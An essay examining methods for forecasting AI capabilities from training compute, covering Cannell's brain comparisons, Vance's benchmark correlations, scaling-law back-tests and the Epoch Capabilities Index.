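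As with benchmark scores, better methods may account for some of the apparent effect of compute, since the nine networks' ranks by P and by release year have a correlation of 0.92. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra describing research by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a hundredfold between AlexNet in 2012 and CLIP in 2021, while P rose about 2,000-fold.

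The forecast depends most on comparisons between networks and brains, because they determine its estimate of how much compute an AI model needs to match a person. Cannell makes the following comparisons.

| Network | Task | P | Cannell's comparison | P of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Atari games | 4 × 10¹⁵ | Honey bee, perhaps lizard | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| CLIP | Recognising images | 10²¹ | Between owl monkey and human visual cortex | 10²¹ to about 10²⁴ |
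| VPT | Minecraft | 5 × 10²² | Cat, or between cat and raven | 2 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 and Chinchilla | Text | 3 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ | Approaching human language areas | 10²⁴ |

He has the most evidence for vision and language. CLIP recognised a wide variety of images at or above human level. Brain-imaging studies found that language models represent words in similar ways to the brain's language areas, and for some tasks the best models predicted all of the explainable variation in brain activity. These imaging results are good evidence of similar representations, but weaker evidence that the models were as capable as the language areas.

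The comparisons also depend on how much of the brain one counts. Cannell estimates that classifying images involves only about 10% of the neurons used for vision. Counting only those would lower the monkey's P to about 10²⁰, a tenth of CLIP's.

His other two comparisons don't fit P closely. DQN used 25 to 2,500 times less compute than the animals he thinks it resembles. VPT used 25 times more than a cat and 2.5 times more than a raven, although he places it between them in intelligence. These errors are small on a scale from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵, but they can move a forecast by several years.

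### The disagreement over VPT

OpenAI trained VPT on 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, then improved it by trial and error until it could make diamond tools. Cannell added it to his examples in October 2022 during an online discussion of the model. He had said he chose his original 16 examples "semi-randomly", by rough importance and well before doing any calculations, but that description doesn't apply to VPT.

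Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as trained or expert humans. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who helped organise a Minecraft competition for AI systems, called this wildly false. If it were true, he said, an entrant who started from VPT would be almost certain to win one of the competition's special awards that year. After reading the rules, Cannell largely agreed, and noted that his claim also contradicted his own model, because VPT had used far less compute than a human brain. He changed the text to describe only VPT's ability to craft diamond tools and gave the award a 20% chance of being claimed, which Shah thought reasonable.

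Shah still rated VPT well below a cat, partly because Minecraft is much less varied than the real world. He also suspected that VPT had memorised common human strategies and wasn't especially good at planning or solving puzzles. Cannell replied that many house cats see little beyond one house, and that a system like VPT could probably learn to play a realistic cat simulator. He added that cats get useful behaviours, such as walking and jumping, from parts of the brain that don't need to learn them. Shah accepted that Cannell's ranking would be more sensible if it left out these innate abilities. They therefore disagreed partly about whether to rank the whole animal or only what its brain learns.

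Judgements of Gato, a DeepMind network that performs many tasks, differed even more. One reader thought it less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell placed it closer to a raven, without looking up its training compute. DeepMind trained Gato on 256 TPUv3 chips for four days, which could provide at most about 10²² operations, so its P was probably between a cat's and a raven's. Cannell's guess fits his model well, although he knew the model when he guessed. If the reader was right, Gato was less capable than a lizard despite using hundreds of times more compute than a lizard's brain.

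### What a blind test would need

A fair test would use different people to judge intelligence and to calculate P. At least two groups of judges would rank the systems on specified abilities without knowing the systems' compute or the theory, and researchers would measure how often the groups agree. Researchers would also have to fix the list of systems beforehand, using a rule that includes disappointing networks and animals that are awkward for the theory, such as the pilot whale.

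The list should contain many pairs that P and its rivals put in opposite orders. For example, Llama 3 8B used about twice as much compute as GPT-3 but has about a twentieth of the parameters. If P and N disagreed about ten independent pairs, there would be only about a 1% chance of the judges siding with P on at least nine by luck. Adding pairs that P and N put in the same order, even hundreds of them, would not help compare the two.

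### The dispute over biological anchors

Cannell argued that his model fits the past better than Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as biological anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute AGI might need from several comparisons with biology, then calculated when developers could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her calculation for a brain-sized network assumed about 10¹⁵ parameters and H × 10³⁰ FLOP of training. H, the "horizon", reflects how long the system must wait to learn how well it did.

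Cannell claimed that the same method would have overestimated the compute needed for human or primate vision by orders of magnitude. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, thought the two models fit past progress about equally well and asked to see the calculation. A rough version supports Cannell. On his figures, an owl monkey's visual cortex has a thousandth of the human brain's capacity. If data grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of size, so an estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP for the human brain falls to 10²⁴ for the monkey's visual cortex, even with H at 1. CLIP used about 10²¹, a thousand times less. But this counts against Cotra only if CLIP matches a monkey's vision. Kokotajlo found the vision example persuasive but questioned whether existing AI was as impressive as a bee or a raven.

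They also disagreed about the horizon. Cannell argued that if it affected training, research on scaling would already have found the effect. Kokotajlo dismissed this as an appeal to authority. He added that Cotra's model with his preferred parameter values would predict transformative AI in the 2020s, so he objected to some of her numbers more than to her method.

In another exchange, Cannell said Cotra's model wasn't really Bayesian. In his view, a Bayesian model must combine a prior that penalises complexity with a likelihood that measures how well the model fits past evidence. A defender of Cotra agreed that Cannell's model fit the past better but said Cannell had spent little effort showing this and was using "Bayesian" in an unusual way. In ordinary usage, a model can be Bayesian without a simplicity prior, and neither forecast calculated a likelihood for past AI systems. Cannell replied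 that he had described his method in enough detail for readers to predict the result. He acknowledged that he hadn't looked at Cotra's report while writing his piece and would need to study it more closely.

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten considers about twenty years too late. The blog mostly attributes the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the measured rate was about 200%. An updated version of her model gives 2030 when it uses measured growth rates. This is close to Cannell's date, but the two models assume AGI needs very different amounts of compute, so their agreement is little evidence for either assumption. Cannell's formula also has no term for algorithmic progress.

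### From the ranking to 2032

Besides his fit to known results, Cannell cites an advance prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* he reads as forecasting AGI around 2028. Others who checked the book disagree about whether that date was for intelligent machines or only for computers powerful enough to run them. *Scaling Hypothesis* also credits Moravec and others with estimating decades ago that affordable computers would support insect-level AI in the 2010s and the first sub-human systems in the 2020s. On either reading of the book, these forecasts support the idea that compute affects when AI arrives, but they don't test P against N or D.

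The forecast also depends on how Cannell converts brain activity into computer operations. He estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, then multiplies by 100 because artificial networks do similar work less sparsely. Applying the same multiplier to every brain wouldn't change how the brains rank against each other, but removing it would lower the human brain's P to 10²³, less than GPT-3 used. Astral Codex Ten reports from Epoch AI's data that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a factor of 100 equals about 3.6 years of growth, and the 25-fold mismatches for DQN and VPT equal about 2.5 years each.

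Some models have already passed Cannell's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its P is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times his estimate for a human brain. He had predicted that many models would exceed the brain's compute without becoming AGI, because they would also need suitable designs, training environments and objectives. On this view, reaching the brain's P makes AGI possible, and its arrival then depends on how quickly developers find those other ingredients. Cannell based the 75% on a rough judgement of how quickly they would do so, after allowing for the possibilities that hardware progress ends, that the human brain is exceptional in some way, and that companies prefer narrower AI. The ranking contains almost no information about any of these.

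## Public benchmark scores across many models

Public benchmarks provide thousands of scores, which Cannell's ranking lacked, and many developers also publish the sizes of their language models. In 2022 Alyssa Vance used such scores to test whether fast improvement on a task at one step in model size predicts fast improvement at the next. It should if some tasks respond to scale more than others.

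### Gains that didn't predict the next gain

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a post by Vance on the forum LessWrong, takes scores from the papers that introduced the language model families Gopher and Chinchilla, from DeepMind, and PaLM, from Google. For each task in BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, Vance calculated the gain in score from a small Gopher model to one with 7 billion parameters, and the gain from there to the largest, which has 280 billion. Across tasks, the correlation between the two gains was about zero.

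The exam subjects in MMLU gave the same result. For PaLM, a subject's gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for only 4% of the variation in its gain from 62 to 540 billion. A task's improvement on Gopher also did not predict its further improvement on Chinchilla. This comparison is weak evidence about scale, because Chinchilla used about as much compute as the largest Gopher model, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

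Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, objected that percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%, where many task scores lie. Gwern also argued that scores are noisy when a task has few questions or a model is trained only once, since retraining it from a different random start would change some of its answers. Gwern added that 62 tasks run on the same few models amount to only one comparison, and that two models only one order of magnitude apart cover too narrow a range. This much measurement error would push any correlation towards zero.

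Vance repeated the Gopher analysis with logits instead of percentages, and the correlation was still zero. Few MMLU scores were above 90%, so a ceiling was unlikely to be the cause. Vance also replied that very noisy scores should make the correlation negative, and simulated 60 tasks to show this. A commenter pointed out that the smallest Gopher models did show a negative correlation, and that the PaLM gains seemed to have a positive one.

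### What a correlation of zero means

A short derivation shows why noise makes the correlation negative. Let each task have its own true gain, g, which is the same at both steps and varies between tasks with variance τ². Each measured score also contains independent noise, e, with variance σ². For three models in order of size,

first gain = g + e₂ − e₁

second gain = g + e₃ − e₂

The noise in the middle model's score, e₂, appears in both gains with opposite signs. If that model is lucky on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. The covariance of the gains is therefore τ² − σ², and each has variance τ² + 2σ², so

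correlation = (τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

If there are no real differences between tasks, τ is zero and the correlation is −0.5. The correlation is zero when τ and σ are equal. The −σ² term disappears when the two gains being compared share no model, such as the gain from model 1 to model 2 and the gain from model 3 to model 4.

| τ as a multiple of σ | Correlation, shared middle model | Correlation, no shared model |
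|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

A correlation of zero is therefore compatible with real, lasting differences between tasks. Many MMLU subjects have about 100 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 5 points. Some of that error cancels when two models answer the same questions, but randomness in training adds more. If σ is 5 points, true gains that vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points would produce Vance's result.

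Vance considered this explanation but thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel exactly every time. Approximate cancellation would be enough, because with 60 tasks a correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so a true value anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25 is hard to tell from zero. That range covers values of τ from about 0.6 to 1.4 times σ. Several of the comparisons also reused the same Gopher scores, so they were not independent.

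The correlation also does not depend on the average gain. If every task gained exactly 15 points per step, a forecaster could predict each new score to within the noise, yet the correlation between successive gains would be −0.5. Vance's test measures how well one can predict which tasks will improve more than others, but a forecaster may only need to know how much tasks improve on average.

Readers of the post proposed a different explanation: performance on each task stays near chance, improves abruptly at some unpredictable model size, and then levels off. If each task has a 10% chance of jumping at each of the two steps, and can jump only once, the correlation is −0.11 even without noise. With 60 tasks, a correlation that small would also look like zero.

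If noise hides lasting differences between tasks, longer tests and more models would reveal them and improve forecasts. If performance on a task jumps abruptly, better measurement of small models would help much less, because their scores contain no sign of the jump. One reader noted that testing models closer together in size could distinguish the two explanations by showing whether a task improves over several steps or only one. Vance's data included too few model sizes to show this.

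### Back-tests with more models

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* covers 36 model sizes spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. He then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the amount needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of parameters and data. A small model trained on far too much text, or a large one trained on too little, therefore gets less scaled compute than it actually used.

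Owen fitted an S-curve between scaled compute and benchmark scores, then back-tested it by withholding the models above a compute cut-off and predicting their scores. For overall scores on BIG-bench and MMLU, the average error was 6 percentage points when he predicted across one order of magnitude of compute, and errors grew as he predicted further ahead.

An error of 6 points is small on a steep part of the curve, where ten times the compute might add 30 points, but it is half the 12-point gain that Denain estimates for GPQA Diamond. The test was also probably easier than forecasting a new developer's model, because with about three sizes per architecture, the data used for the fit would have included smaller versions of many of the withheld models.

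Single tasks varied more. The error was below 10% for over half of them but much larger for a minority, especially multiple-choice tasks. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice scores depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. Even so, the curves predicted single tasks better than chance and better than each task's average score did.

Averaging across tasks helps because errors specific to one task partly cancel. If each task's prediction has a task-specific error with a standard deviation of 12 points and an error shared by all tasks with a standard deviation of 5, the total error for a single task has a standard deviation of 13 points. For the average of 25 tasks, it is √(5² + 12²/25), or about 5.5 points. Adding more tasks can't bring it below 5, because a model with an unusually good recipe does better than expected on all of them.

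Averaging also smooths out jumps. If 25 tasks each jump at a different scale, their average rises gradually, as in Michaud and colleagues' artificial dataset. A curve can therefore fit an overall score well even when single tasks change abruptly, and the back-tests don't rule out the explanation Vance's readers proposed. Owen found that steep rises were hard to predict from models that still performed poorly. He also concluded that analyses with only a few models had missed a pattern visible in a longer series.

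He extrapolates that BIG-bench scores would pass 80%, which he counts as human level, at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. With errors of this size, the chance of passing 80% reaches roughly 90% only at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is eight times as much compute. That gap is about 20 months if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

### A common scale for different families

Owen's conversion to scaled compute corrects for the balance of parameters and data, but it assumes developers are equally efficient in every other way. Ruan and colleagues drop that assumption in their *observational scaling laws*, which they built from about 100 public models without training any of their own.

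"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" starts with a table of scores for 77 base models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. It then applies *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component behaves like a general average and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives most weight to reasoning and the third to programming. Together, the three account for about 97%.

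They related these components to compute separately in each family:

S = θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

Here S is a model's position on a component, and θ_f and ν_f are the slope and intercept for family f. For the first component, R² was above 0.9 within families. An R² that high in one family is limited evidence, because open families usually have only three to five sizes. If scores were unrelated to compute, three models would give an R² above 0.9 about one time in five, and five models about one time in 70. The stronger evidence is that the same pattern appeared in many families, including some trained mainly on code or on many languages.

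To predict scores on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the relationship between those scores and the components. They expressed the horizontal axis in "Llama 2-equivalent" compute, meaning the compute a Llama 2 model would need to be as capable. Llama 2 7B used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and the 70B version used ten times that. A model from another family that is halfway between them in capability counts as 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, however much compute its developer used.

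They tested the method on four tasks, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had described the ability as appearing suddenly with scale. In the standard test, they fitted the curves to 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models that used more. For arithmetic, they cut the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the weaker models already had near-perfect scores. The predictions were accurate, with much lower squared errors than curves fitted directly to training compute.

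They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions again held up well. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary back-test, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that didn't exist yet. It also counts against the idea that all sudden improvements are unpredictable, at least for these tasks.

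But the tests mostly used some benchmark scores to predict others, a point the team revised the paper in July 2024 to emphasise. Forecasting from compute alone would also require θ_f and ν_f for the model's family, which can't be estimated in advance for a new developer's first model. The poor results for raw compute suggest how much accuracy is lost without those values. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't allow for test questions leaking into training data, or for differences in efficiency within a family.

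### How pooling families changes the slope

Four invented models show how ignoring model families can distort the estimated link between compute and scores. Family A has two models, trained with 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, which score 50% and 60%. Family B's models were trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the second also scores 10 points higher than the first. The table shows how the slope of a single line through all four models depends on family B's efficiency.

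| Family B's scores | Position relative to A's line | Pooled slope per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 30 points below | −2 |
| 45% and 55% | 25 points below | 0 |
| 70% and 80% | On the line | 10 |
| 80% and 90% | 10 points above | 14 |

Every developer in the table gains 10 points from ten times the compute, yet the pooled data can show a gain of 14, no gain or a loss. When all families share a slope b but have their own intercepts aⱼ, the fitted line has

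pooled slope = b + covariance(aⱼ, log₁₀ C) / variance(log₁₀ C)

The second term is zero only if efficiency is unrelated to compute. Giving each family its own intercept removes this term and recovers the slope of 10. The slope estimate then depends only on families with models of different sizes.

The direction of the bias among real developers is uncertain. The pooled slope would be too steep if developers save their largest runs for their best recipes, and too shallow if some developers specialize in small, efficient models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers do, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Microsoft's Phi models, which are small, were also clear outliers in Ruan and colleagues' data, probably because some of their training text came from other models, whose compute is not included in the figures.

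Mertens and colleagues checked whether developers with larger models were less efficient in general. The estimate suggested that they were, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. With only a handful of major developers, it is hard to tell a general pattern from the habits of one or two companies.

### The best attainable score instead of the average

A developer planning a training run may care less about the average model's score than about the score a good model can reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute should fall on or below. It uses thousands of fine-tuned models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and assigns each one the training compute of its base model.

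They fit the boundary by *quantile regression*. Ordinary regression penalises a miss equally whether a model is above or below the curve. Here a model r points above the curve adds 0.98 × r to the penalty, while one r points below adds only 0.02 × r. Being too low is 49 times as costly as being too high by the same amount, so the curve settles where about 2% of the models are above it. They give it the shape of an S with a free floor and ceiling:

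boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + β × log₁₀ C)))

where y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L the ceiling and β is at least zero. At 10²⁴ FLOP the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

The highest score at each level of compute would be a less reliable guide, because it tends to rise as people submit more models, even if the models get no better. It can also depend on one outlier. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%. The higher-scoring model's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", which suggests it may have been tuned to score well on benchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

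To test whether the boundary lasts, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the boundary in one period and checked it in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because a boundary would meet it even if the share of new models above it doubled from 2% to 4%, or if it were far too high and every new model fell below it.

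The fitting penalty is a better check because it also rises when the curve is too high. On later models, the S-curve's penalty was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute, which is evidence that compute helps predict what is attainable. The evidence for the S-shape is weaker, since a much more flexible rising curve had almost exactly the same penalty and a set of separate flat steps had only a slightly higher one.

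Mathematics was the main exception. On MATH Level 5, more new models than expected exceeded the old boundary, which kept moving up. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval in the earliest comparison. Zhang and colleagues later evaluated 2,400 more open models, released up to March 2026. On most tasks, the best scores were still below the old boundaries, and MATH Level 5 was again the main exception.

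These tests measure stability over time, not extrapolation to more compute. When comparing periods, Zhang and colleagues scored new models only if their compute fell within the range that earlier models had covered. The data also contain few distinct compute values. Only 26 base models appear at least ten times in any period, and in the first period two of them, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, account for about two-thirds of the models built on such widely used bases. A hundred more versions of Llama 3 8B would show more precisely what is attainable at that level of compute, but not how the boundary rises with compute.

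Unlike the log-linear model, the boundary doesn't give a range of likely scores for a typical new model, and most new models score well below it. But it may be less sensitive to unpublished failures, because models that developers discard for poor performance would rarely have scored near it.

### Compute and release date

The moving boundary in mathematics suggests that a model's date matters as well as its compute, and Denain gives further evidence from Epoch AI's data. Accuracy on MATH Level 5 rises by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute, though with much more noise than on GPQA Diamond. On both tests, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 do better than older ones trained with the same compute.

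If date and compute both raise scores, a curve fitted to compute alone gives compute some of the credit for newer methods:

fitted slope ≈ b + c × k

Here b is the true gain from ten times the compute, c is the yearly gain from newer methods at fixed compute, and k is how many years later, on average, models with ten times the compute appear. If compute grew 3.6-fold a year and every model kept to that schedule, k would be 1.8 years. If newer methods also added 3 points a year, they would account for 5.4 points of a fitted slope of 12, and compute would account for the other 6.6. A developer who trained a model with today's methods and ten times the compute would therefore gain only 6.6 points.

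Only models that depart from the schedule can separate the two causes. Recent small models are especially informative because they combine new methods with an amount of compute that was common years earlier. Including many of them also lowers k for the whole dataset, which brings the chart's slope closer to b.

Mertens and colleagues separated the effect of compute from that of methods shared across the industry by giving each of three release periods its own intercept. By their estimates, the shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That adds about 0.7 to the logit of an MMLU-Pro score. Over the same time, the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, which adds about 2.9. They conclude that scale accounts for most of the progress at the frontier.

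The results differ for small models. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold, but that figure is a poor measure of general progress. It depends on the single most efficient model in the dataset, so it can grow simply because more people release models.

The effect of date also varies between tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in their data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise comes from compute, because developers now train models of that size on more text. But extra text alone can't easily explain such a large difference between tests. The difference also means that a date correction estimated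 on one benchmark may be wrong for another.

Newer models may also have seen test questions during training, and the resulting higher scores would look like progress in methods. Zhang and colleagues checked for this on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They compared models released before and after its questions appeared, using scores on an older test to adjust for general mathematical ability. Among 90 models, the later ones scored somewhat higher than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and modest contamination is still possible.

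### Models without a compute figure

All of these analyses depend on how much compute each model used, and for many leading models only the company knows this. Denain notes that his trends leave out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Ruan and colleagues could include GPT-4 and Claude 2 only in the parts of their work that predict scores from other scores.

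Models that are missing because their compute is unpublished are not a random sample. In a hypothetical example, models with known compute average 48% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 60% at 10²⁵. A third of all models at the higher level have no published compute, and those models average 75%. The true average at that level is therefore 65%, so the gain from ten times the compute is 17 points instead of 12. The chart would also understate the scatter, because it would leave out the models farthest above the line.

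Finding the missing figures might not restore a simple trend. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which takes extra computation each time someone uses it. Plotting scores against training compute alone would make such a model look unusually efficient. If more developers adopt the same approach, a curve fitted to older models will underestimate the scores of newer ones.

Including uncertain compute estimates creates a different problem. The top models in the first and last periods of Mertens and colleagues' data are Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so growth of almost 5,000-fold implies about 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5, whose size OpenAI has not published. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute would have added 2.1 to the logit instead of 2.9. That is still three times the contribution of shared methods, so their conclusion about the frontier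 would probably still hold. The fitted curve is more sensitive to such an error, because a point at the far end strongly affects the slope, and this one could be off by a factor of ten.

Missing compute figures also make forecasts harder to check. A forecaster may predict that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP will score 80% on some test. If the next leading model scores 70% and its developer doesn't disclose the compute, the forecaster can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the model was trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP.

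## Composite indices and loss as measures of capability

Combining many tests makes a capability score less noisy, but it may not bring scattered models much closer to a line. In the earlier invented example, the 12-point scatter combined differences between recipes, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and other variation of 6.6 points. A perfect score could remove only the other variation, leaving 10 points of scatter from real differences in compute efficiency. The line would still rise 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, so R² would go from 0.36 to 81/(81 + 100), or 0.45.

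A composite index can also cover a wider range of models than any one test. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older common-sense test.

### How the index places models on one scale

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

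expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b the benchmark's slope. (C now stands for capability, so F will stand for training compute.) A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 2.77/α_b index points. That is 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and 35 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08.

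The formula allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on X and 27% on Y. Its capability must be 10 points above X's difficulty and 10 below Y's, so Y is 20 points harder than X. A second model that scores 50% on Y is then 20 points more capable than a third that scores 50% on X.

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, and chose each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to minimise the squared errors. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. This shows that one number per model can summarise the scores well, but it is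 not a back-test, because it uses the same scores as the fit.

If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, C_m = a + k × log₁₀(F), then substituting this into the formula gives

logit of expected score = α_b × (a − D_b) + α_b × k × log₁₀(F)

This is the plain S-curve that analysts fit to single benchmarks, with a slope of α_b × k. A straight line on the index therefore assumes the same form of relationship as before, but for every benchmark at once. The evidence that the line is straight also depends on the S-curve being the right way to convert scores into index points. A lopsided curve would stretch some parts of the scale and could bend the line.

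### Why the index leaves out compute

Epoch AI doesn't use compute or release date to calculate capability scores. If it did, regressing those scores on compute would be partly circular. Suppose capability rises 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a scatter of 6 points, and log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of 1. R² is then 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. If the index moved each model's score halfway towards the value predicted from its compute, the scatter would halve to 3 points and R² would rise to 64/(64 + 9), or 0.88, without any new information about the models.

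Because the index avoids this problem, a trend in it is real evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that estimated capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. This supports a relationship between the two over a much longer range than one benchmark can cover. It doesn't show how much of the rise compute caused, since developers were also improving their methods.

### The Bayesian version and its intervals

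The original method used least squares, and its error bars showed how far a model's capability could move before the fitting error rose by 5%. These bars had no stated probability of containing the true value. The current ECI is Bayesian, so Epoch AI can report the posterior mean of each model's capability with a 90% credible interval.

It treats an observed score as a draw from a beta distribution, which allows only values between 0 and 1. The average is the expected score μ from the formula above, and

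standard deviation = 2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level. If σ_b is 10 points, scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points around an expected score of 50%, 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. A test with 25 independent questions would have this much scatter from the choice of questions alone. For a benchmark with 198 questions, a noise level of 10 points would therefore have to include other things, such as different test settings or models that are unusually good at that kind of task.

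The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a very wide range. The priors for slopes and noise levels are hierarchical, so the estimates for a benchmark with few scores also use information from the other benchmarks. The prior for the typical noise level is centred on 10 points.

Very high and very low scores contain little information about capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model 50 points below the benchmark's difficulty should score 0.7%, and one 70 points below should score 0.1%. A few grading errors would hide this 20-point difference in capability. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling.

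The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes two models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It does this separately for every set of plausible values drawn from the posterior:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c_m − c_S) / (c_G − c_S)

Here c_m, c_S and c_G are the unscaled capabilities of the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two anchor models' scores are fixed at 130 and 150, so they have no uncertainty, even though the models' capabilities are uncertain. That uncertainty appears in all the other models' intervals instead, and it moves their scores together. For instance, if a draw makes the gap between the anchors 5% too large, a model that belongs at 160 gets 158.6 and one that belongs at 170 gets 168.1.

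The credible intervals cover uncertainty from noisy scores, missing scores and the estimated slopes and difficulties. They assume that the S-curve is right, that one number describes each model, and that a model's errors on different benchmarks are independent. The last assumption can make the intervals too narrow. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would roughly double that kind of task's weight in the index without adding any new answers. The intervals also leave out effects that raise scores on many benchmarks without raising ability, such as training on leaked test questions. They describe models that developers have already tested, so they don't measure how far the next model will lie from the compute trend.

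### Using the index in a regression on compute

An analyst who regresses the index on compute should treat each published value as a measurement with error:

published ECI = a + b × log₁₀(F) + recipe scatter + index error

The posterior draws show how large the index errors are and how they are correlated. Suppose the published values scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a typical 90% interval extends 5 points either side, a standard deviation of about 3. If the errors were independent, the recipe scatter would be √(6² − 3²), or 5.2 points. Index error would account for only a small part of the total, so measuring the same models more thoroughly would barely narrow a forecast.

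Ignoring the index errors would slightly overstate the recipe scatter, and it could make the slope look too certain if many of the errors are correlated. Weighting models by their intervals alone would be worse, because the two anchors have intervals of zero width. They would get infinite weight, and the line would have to pass through both. Including the recipe scatter in the weights prevents this, since even a model with an exactly known ECI may lie far from the trend.

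A simpler method is to repeat the regression on each posterior draw and combine the resulting slopes. If the slope has an average standard error of 0.8 within draws and a standard deviation of 0.6 between them, the combined standard error is √(0.8² + 0.6²), or 1.0. This method includes the shared errors, but it somewhat overstates the scatter because each draw adds noise to estimates that already contain some. With either method, the analyst must account for the error in compute separately.

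Analysts can also fit the index and the regression in a single Bayesian model. This accounts for all the errors together, but it pulls the capability estimates of poorly measured AI models towards the compute trend. The resulting capability values therefore can't serve as independent evidence for that trend.

### One ability or several

A single index makes most sense if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which compare the order in which two benchmarks place the same models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks, drawn from a set of more than a dozen, was 0.73. The median for pairs that tested the same kind of skill, such as mathematics or coding, differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs that tested different kinds. These results fit the dominant first component that Ruan and colleagues found.

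Some of these correlations use as few as five shared models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would still have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about one time in nine. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single pair, but the pairs aren't independent because they share models. The median correlation between a benchmark and ECI itself was 0.90, which is weaker evidence for a single ability because those benchmarks are inputs to the index.

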